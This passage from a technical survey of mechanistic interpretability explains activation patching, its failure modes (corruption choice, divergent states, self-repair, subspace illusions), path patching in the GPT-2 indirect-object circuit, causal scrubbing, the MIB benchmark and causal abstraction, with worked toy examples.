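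where *d* is some measure of the difference between two outputs. They train language models to predict such outcomes, and use the real experiments as the answer key. This works because a claim about a patch is true or false, and anyone with the network's weights can check it. But they write the result of deleting words from the input in almost the same way, and use it as an answer key too, so being checkable does not set patching apart from occlusion.

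A patch supports a claim about how much replacing a particular state, at a particular place, changes a particular measure on particular input pairs. Meng and colleagues' main result is that restoring the clean hidden state at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject, raises the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, over 1,000 known facts whose subjects they had corrupted with noise. Leaving out any of these details makes the claim broader than the patch supports. "Layer 15 matters for facts" omits the token, the measure and the prompts. "Layer 15 stores facts" goes further, because a state can carry information that the network retrieved or stored somewhere else.

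## When a patching result misleads

Anyone who repeats a patch with the same network, prompts and measure should get the same number. But researchers use patching to infer which internal states a network relies on when nobody is intervening, and that inference can be wrong for several reasons.

### Same network, different settings

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for factual recall in GPT-2 XL with two kinds of corruption: the noise used in causal tracing, and swapping the subject for a similar one, which leaves an ordinary sentence. Using 145 pairs of prompts, they restored MLP activations at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with swapped subjects. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in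 GPT-J, however, swapped prompts localized the effect more sharply than noise did.

The measure matters too. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

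Measured by probability, the last token of the subject dominates. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total.

Restoring several layers at once also inflates the peak effect. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Meng and colleagues got their MLP result from windows of ten layers, so it describes the layers' combined effect and can't be divided among them.

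Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information. Their evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the office, John handed a pen to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved, including "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the name movers split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When they instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the name movers kept their usual pattern with the names reversed. Restoring the S-inhibition heads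 recovered the whole logit difference after the name replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only 0.49 of it after noise.

Probability can also mislead because it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small contains "negative name movers", heads that push against the correct name. In the swapped runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. One negative name mover scored −0.022 and went undetected. Logit difference, which has no such floor, detected it.

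Different corruptions can trace different information, which may explain some of the disagreement between patching results. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique, presumably for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying a range of prompts and several measures, at least one continuous and roughly linear in the logits. But this explanation does not cover a corruption that breaks the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for such breakage tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, but they recommend swapping tokens wherever possible.

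### States that no input produces

Even with two ordinary prompts, a patched run combines states that may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the values of two neurons always fall inside a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind must eventually produce values outside the region that natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

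Three common methods also produced states that differed measurably from the natural ones. The first adds the average difference between two classes, the second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to break states into features), and the third swaps a learned subspace between runs.

Being unnatural is harmless if nothing downstream responds to the difference. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix *W*, then adding any vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 changes nothing. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it switches on a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Their example is a small network that takes a state with four entries and computes a score:

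$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A positive score means class A. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so the patch appears to have turned B into A. But the whole score comes from the third term of the score, which is zero for all four natural states. Moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), returns the score to 0.

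The same patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class to this network, a signal between 0.75 and 1 made the network assign the patched state to the third class, which it would not do with a natural state. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which they call infeasible.

These examples show that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason, but not how often this happens in real models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during language-model training, cites Grant and colleagues for the stronger claim that a non-trivial share of large patching effects are spurious. But they measured how far patched states diverge and did not count spurious effects.

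The library automatically checks for such cases. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags a patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean, adjusted for the spread in each direction) exceeds 2. If the patch also shifts the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, the library labels the divergence pernicious. This check is crude because a large effect doesn't reveal which pathway caused it. Also, the typical distance for Gaussian vectors with 768 entries is about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the software rescales the distance.

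When researchers learn which subspace to swap, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty that pulls patched states towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still gave the intended result more than 99% of the time. Subspaces with less divergence also transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

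Input attribution has the same weakness, because a photograph with a grey square over it is also unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and Nanda point out that earlier work on feature attribution raised this concern.

### Components that compensate

Removing a component can also change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a network to keep backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was imperfect, and its size varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the effect of the missing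 head. They identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream and can therefore amplify what remains after an ablation. The other is a sparse set of neurons that normally counteract the head's contribution and do so less when the head is removed.

Self-repair hides causes because an ablation measures the drop in output after other components have compensated. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit difference, and removing it makes a backup add 1. The output falls by 2, so a researcher who takes 2 as the head's contribution underestimates it by a third. With full compensation, the head would seem irrelevant. Backups that are always active, like the two heads joined by a maximum, also hide each other, but in self-repair the backup changes its behaviour in response to the ablation.

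Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later component opposes the head even in the normal run, in proportion to the head's signal, rather than switching on as a backup. Suppose the head adds 3 and the later component subtracts 1, for a total of 2. If the head is removed, the later component has nothing to oppose, so the total falls to 0. The drop is again 2, so one ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, but halving the head's signal can. If the later component opposes the head proportionally, it would then subtract 0.5, and the output would fall by 1. If it is a backup that stays off until the head is gone, the output would fall by 1.5.

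Ahmad and colleagues ran a graded experiment of this kind on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They moved these "core" neurons in steps from their value on a statement towards their value on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. The dose *λ* is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value. At each dose, they measured the contribution *E* of a later component *r* and fitted a straight line:

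$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope *γ* opposes the core, and one with a positive slope passes the signal on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear pattern, and all seven opposed the core.

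The fit is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. Ahmad and colleagues note that two intermediate doses can't rule out other smooth curves, and that the response levels off beyond −1. They also chose components that write words connected with truth or falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. Their results conflict with part of the earlier explanation, because normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited.

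Whether self-repair makes an ablation result wrong depends on the claim. A small drop accurately measures the effect of removing the head and letting the rest of the network respond, but it is a poor measure of what the head was contributing before the ablation.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues backed up their tracing results by editing weights with a method called ROME. It makes a small change to one MLP layer's output matrix so that the network gives a new answer for a chosen subject. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, we would expect edits to work best there.

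Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well editing that layer works. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they ran causal tracing and used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers. They measured success by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

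In the tests by Hase and colleagues, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more variance for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing task resembled tracing, with a noised subject and the goal of raising the probability of the true answer.

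Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They think tracing shows where a representation carries information during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. The result therefore leaves the measured tracing effects intact but removes one piece of evidence about where the network stores the fact. If edits succeed at nearly every layer, success at one layer can't confirm that the fact is stored there.

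### A direction that works by accident

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a mechanism that could explain these edits, and it threatens a finer kind of patching as well. A component's activation usually carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers often replace only its value along one direction. With *v* a vector of length 1, and *h_b* and *h_s* the activations on the base and source inputs, the patched activation is

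$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_b+(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

Patching along *v* can change the output as predicted even when *v* is not where the network represents the property. Makelov and colleagues show that this can happen when *v* combines two unrelated directions. One is causally disconnected, which means it varies with the property but nothing downstream responds to it. The other is dormant, which means it would affect the output if it changed, but it stays constant across the inputs. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one, which changes the output.

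Their toy network copies a number *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, patching along the direction midway between the first two units changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged.

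MLP layers have many dimensions that make this possible. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on its output. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

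| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP has a large effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly *helps* the network choose the correct name. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, although "disconnected" is only approximate there. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the directions that don't affect the three name movers.

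They then connected this to fact editing by closely approximating ROME's edits at layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction. Those interventions had almost no success once they removed the disconnected part. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed.

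### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly object that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, because a network's natural activations can vary along directions that later layers ignore. Losing the effect when that part is removed therefore does not prove an illusion. In the toy network, they apply the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shortened vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

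The example is weaker than it looks, because patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues either. It also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so it can't separate the two in a network with a single output. The general objection still holds, since a disconnected part is not in itself a sign of error.

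Wu and colleagues' experimental objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the network's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They count this as a failure to find anything, and compare it with about 85% in their own work on another model. They add that the percentage of logit difference removed can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the difference without changing the choice. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that half is a lot for one component, because three such components together would reverse the answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, with no other facts to test it on, so it may represent nothing more general than "give the other prompt's answer".

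The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got success rates of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and neither group thinks that this MLP direction is where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. They disagree about how to interpret a direction that passes the behavioural test but depends on a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about a distributed representation, while Makelov and colleagues would suspect an artefact, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

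Grant and colleagues, who share a co-author with the reply, later classed the dormant case as a form of divergence, since a dormant direction by definition doesn't vary across natural inputs. But divergence alone isn't enough to identify an illusion. Patching the third unit of the toy network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. There, the mismatch is in a unit that doesn't affect the output, whereas the illusory patch acts through a unit that is normally inactive. This distinction assumes that the three units are the right parts to analyze. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix MLP layers with other components, and that the evidence that these do different jobs is a reason not to mix them.

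### Which problems further interventions can detect

Sensitivity to settings is the easiest problem to detect, because trying another corruption or measure only requires more runs. Compensation is harder to detect, because researchers have to weaken a component gradually and measure later components at each step. Such an experiment could have refuted the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues predicted. Researchers can also test the inference from storage to editing, but they have to change weights instead of activations.

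Researchers can't always detect when a patch has produced an unnatural state. They can move the patched state back towards natural ones and see whether the effect survives, or check whether the patch activates units that natural inputs leave inactive. Either check can reveal a hidden pathway, but a patch that passes both may still cause a change that appears only in an untested context.

A researcher who finds a suspicious direction can patch the whole component, remove the disconnected part, or look for the same information in the residual stream. These experiments can show that a single-direction patch misrepresents the component as a whole. They can't determine whether the component contains two real signals that normally cancel or no signal at all. Makelov and colleagues prefer the second reading because near-perfect cancellation in layer after layer seems unlikely, but no patch in their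 study tests that judgement directly.

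## Path patching: testing a connection between components

Replacing a component's activation changes everything downstream that depends on it, so the measured effect combines all the routes from that component to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same when a researcher patches component A. In one, A influences the output only through component B. In the other, A influences the output directly, and B also receives A's signal and boosts or partly cancels it. Telling them apart requires path patching, which corrupts the signal A sends along one route and leaves its other routes unchanged.

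### One component, two routes

Suppose head A has the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Head B computes 2A, and the output is A + B, which is 3 on the clean input.

| Where the corrupted value of A goes | A, as it reaches the output directly | B | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| only to the output | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
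| only to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The effects of the two routes add up to the full effect because this network is linear, but path effects are not shares of a total in general. If the output were A × B instead, it would be 2 on the clean input, and corrupting either route alone would reduce it to 0. The separate effects would sum to 4, but corrupting A everywhere would lower the output by only 2.

Patching B would also reveal the second route here, but only because A is B's only input. A transformer head reads from all earlier heads and MLPs. Corrupting the head removes everything it got from them, and the result doesn't show how much of that came from A.

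In a second network, A contributes 3A to the output directly and B contributes nothing, but the output is the same as the first network's for every input. Occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME depend only on how outputs vary with inputs, so they can't distinguish the two networks. Path patching distinguishes them by measuring the effects of the direct route and the route through B, which are 1 and 2 in the first network and 3 and 0 in the second. It therefore supports claims about which component passes a signal to which other component, and how much the output depends on that signal. A list of scores for input features can't express these claims.

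### The procedure in a transformer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace connections between attention heads. The procedure needs a sender, whose signal changes, and a receiver, which gets the changed signal:

1. Run the network on the original input and on an altered input, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Start another run on the original input, but give the sender the value it had on the altered input.
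3. Freeze all the other attention heads at their original values, so that the change can't travel through them.
4. Recompute the receiver's input and save it.
5. Run the network on the original input again, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved version. Let everything after the receiver respond as usual, and measure the output.

Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, step 4 can be simple. If the MLPs are frozen too, and we ignore normalisation, the receiver's new input is the old one plus the change in the sender's output:

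$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{original}} + \bigl(h_{\text{altered}} - h_{\text{original}}\bigr)$$

The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, in which case the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. It can also be the query, key or value input of a later attention head. The head compares a query, computed at the position where it writes, with a key at each position it can read from. These comparisons determine its attention weights, and the values determine what it copies. Patching the three inputs separately shows whether the sender changes which positions the later head attends to or what it copies from them.

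Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but recomputed the MLPs, so their "direct" paths include routes through MLPs. Freezing the MLPs as well would measure a narrower path and could give a different number.

### A circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small does the IOI task. They built prompts from 15 templates, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The altered inputs kept the template but used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no single plausible answer.

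They worked backwards from the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) had a strong positive direct effect on the logit difference, and two others had a strong negative one. They then made the queries of the three positive heads the receivers and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence them. Tracing the values of those four led to earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven classes:

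| Class | Heads | Apparent role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | signal the same repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
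| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | take over if the name movers are removed |

Input attribution might give high scores to "Mary" and to both occurrences of "John", but it would not show that the second "John" affects the output by changing which tokens later heads attend to.

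Wang and colleagues needed other tests besides path patching to establish what each class does. To show that the name movers copy names, they passed the network's representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

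"Interpretability in the Wild" used ordinary activation patching to study what the S-inhibition heads transmit. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences that had other names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. When the replacement came from sentences in which "Mary" and the first "John" had swapped places, the logit difference fell to −0.99, meaning that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The heads therefore transmit mostly the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser extent the name itself.

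Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

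### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a claim about many components at once, so Wang and colleagues tested it as a whole. They removed a component by replacing its activation with its average over the prompts with three unrelated names. In what follows, *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *F* is the average logit difference when only the listed components are left intact. *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without the set of components *K*.

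**Faithfulness** requires *F*(*C*) to be close to *F*(*M*). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If two identical groups of heads can each do the whole task, either group is faithful on its own.

**Completeness** deals with this by requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this gap should be small:

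$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\bigr|$$

In the example of two identical groups, removing the group that the circuit contains leaves the circuit empty, while the full model still works. The real circuit has too many subsets to test them all. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that built up subsets to maximize the gap found one with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit failed this test.

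**Minimality** requires every component in the circuit to make a difference when some set of the others has been removed. The test removes the others first because a backup head has little effect while the name movers are working. Each component in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

One number isn't enough to judge a circuit. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and some weaker ones, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Tests on random subsets easily revealed that it was incomplete, but under the targeted search both circuits did about equally badly.

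Later work has made these criteria stricter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal statistical tests to published circuits and reports that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. Researchers also still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines both GPT-2 small's failures and its successes on it, and reports that the model was 79.7% accurate in its run.

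### From finding paths to testing a hypothesis

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method from single connections to any set of paths. A researcher first hypothesises which paths matter for a behaviour on a given dataset, then gives all the other paths a different input. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should stay the same.

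To change some paths without disturbing others, they rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The network with heads A and B has two paths, so it gets two copies. With *G* for the network, *x* for the original input, *x′* for the other input, *G_H* for the network when only the important paths receive *x*, and *δ* for a measure of difference between outputs, the score is:

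$$\text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta\bigl(G(x),\,G_H(x,x')\bigr)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta\bigl(G(x),\,G(x')\bigr)\bigr]}$$

To test the hypothesis that only the route through B matters, the direct route is given the corrupted input, and the output falls from 3 to 2. The error is 1 out of a total effect of 3, so the hypothesis explains 67% of the effect. The hypothesis that only the direct route matters explains 33%. Including both routes gives 100%, but including every path always does, so a high score is informative only if the hypothesis leaves out many paths.

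Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a popular account of induction, the behaviour of continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan". In the standard account, an early head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" attends to the position marked with the current token and copies the token there. The researchers used a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and 100,000 passages of web text. In this experiment, a score of 0% meant that an explanation did no better than assuming the two induction heads were irrelevant.

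The standard account identified a real mechanism but explained only 28.2%. Letting the induction heads read the current token both directly and through first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and letting them also match up to three consecutive tokens raised it to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then examined the remaining errors and noticed that one head also favoured words that had already appeared, whether or not the preceding words matched. Adding paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%.

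Even a perfect score would not prove that a hypothesis is complete. If a network decides by majority vote among identical components, any majority of them explains 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that the faithfulness test Wang and colleagues used compares averages, so a circuit whose output is too high on some prompts and too low on others can look accurate.

### Testing what the components compute

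Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests hypotheses about what information travels along the important paths, as well as which paths are important. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first is above 3, component B computes whether the second is above 3, and a later component D computes whether at least one of these two numbers is above 3. If the hypothesis is correct, A should carry the same information on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. Swapping A's activation between these inputs should therefore not change the network's output.

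Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that a hypothesis permits in the same run. The algorithm works backwards from the output. It replaces each activation that is important under the hypothesis with one from a random input that has the same value of the claimed feature, and replaces unimportant activations with ones from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

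Redwood Research prefers this kind of resampling to setting activations to zero or to their mean. Calling a component unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that later components could do without its usual range of values. Replacing its activation with one from another input keeps the value within that range but removes its connection to the right answer.

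The researchers tested claims about a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They identified three heads that pass important information to the output. When they added a specific account of how two of these heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the network's performance. It recovered 84% with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both accounts. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it can fail in more ways. For induction in a two-layer model, a simple hypothesis recovered 35% and a refined one recovered 86%.

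Nobody has settled how high such a percentage needs to be. A few months into the work, the research team conceded in a comment that it was unclear whether the scores meant "mostly right" or "basically wrong". Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon the field. A reply pointed out that explanations of tiny networks for modular arithmetic had held up well under the same test.

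Causal scrubbing can also accept false hypotheses. If two features always occur together in the data, it can't show which of them a component represents. A hypothesis that ignores components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers, may score too well, because scrambling those components can improve performance and hide other errors.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

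Methods were hard to compare because each study had chosen its own tests. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set common tasks, models and input pairs. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

In the circuit track, a method ranks a network's connections by importance. The benchmark then uses the ranking to build circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures how faithful each circuit is. Two scores summarize the results. The circuit-model distance is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness, and is higher for methods that find components that help with the task.

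Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit, so they could check rankings against it. The last column gives the probability that a connection in that circuit ranks above one outside it. Chance is 0.5, and higher is better.

| Method | Distance, indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Distance, indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
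| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimating patching effects from gradients at several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Comparing vectors, with no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The gradient estimate, a form of attribution patching, did best overall. Surprisingly, it often beat the exact experiment it approximates. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that they may have run the slow exact method on too few examples. They also note that the exact method patches one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of patching many at once. But the gradient estimate has the same limitation, so this second explanation can't fully account for the result.

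The method that compared vectors without intervening usually beat a random ranking, and on the known circuit it matched the gradient estimate. Another gradient variant scored 0.81. A method can therefore find useful candidates for a circuit without interventions, but testing the circuit requires them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community-wide comparison that builds on the benchmark. In one entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried combining circuit-finding methods, for example by averaging the scores each method gives a connection.

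The benchmark's other track tests whether part of an activation plays the role of a particular variable. One proposed variable is the carry digit in two-digit addition, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a researcher has found where a network stores this digit, then transferring that part of the activation from the second sum to the first should change the network's answer from 42 to 32.

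Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed variable to learn which part of the activations to intervene on, did best overall. For multiple-choice questions about colours, the position of the correct option behaved as predicted in 91% to 100% of interventions at the best layer, depending on the model. For the carried 1, the method reached only 65% in Llama-3.1, and results for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use such a variable, or may encode it in a form that the methods can't isolate.

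## Causal abstraction: testing what an internal state stands for

A circuit shows which components pass signals to one another, but not what the signals mean. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the S-inhibition heads transmit the position of the repeated name is a claim about meaning, as is the claim that a state holds the carried 1 in an addition. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such claims are true. To test one, a researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, pairs its variables with parts of the network, and checks whether interventions on the variables and on their paired parts have matching results.

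### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce the method with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose the network always outputs the right total. One hypothesis is that it first adds *x* and *y*, holds the sum in some internal state *L*, and adds *z* later. The simple model for this hypothesis, called the high-level causal model, has one intermediate variable:

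$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z$$

Ordinary runs can't test the hypothesis, because a network that adds *y* and *z* first gives the same totals. The researcher can test it with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input while fixing *L* at the value it has on a source input.

In this example, the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7), for which *S* is 9. If *L* holds *S*, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 after the swap, and any other output counts against the hypothesis. The table shows what the network would output if *L* supplied something other than *S* and the network got the rest from the base input by other routes.

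| What *L* supplies to the rest of the network | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| *x* | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *z* | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |
| *x* + *y* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| the whole total | 16 |

The predicted output, 12, is not the correct total for either input, but in the high-level model it is exactly what a state holding *x* + *y* should produce. A researcher who measured only how far the patch had moved the output from the base's total towards the source's would get (12 − 6)/(16 − 6) = 0.6 and might wrongly report a partial effect.

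One swap can't rule out every rival hypothesis. If *L* supplied *y*, for example, the output would be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, the same as if it supplied *x*, so telling the two apart requires another source input. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, few enough to test them all on a small network.

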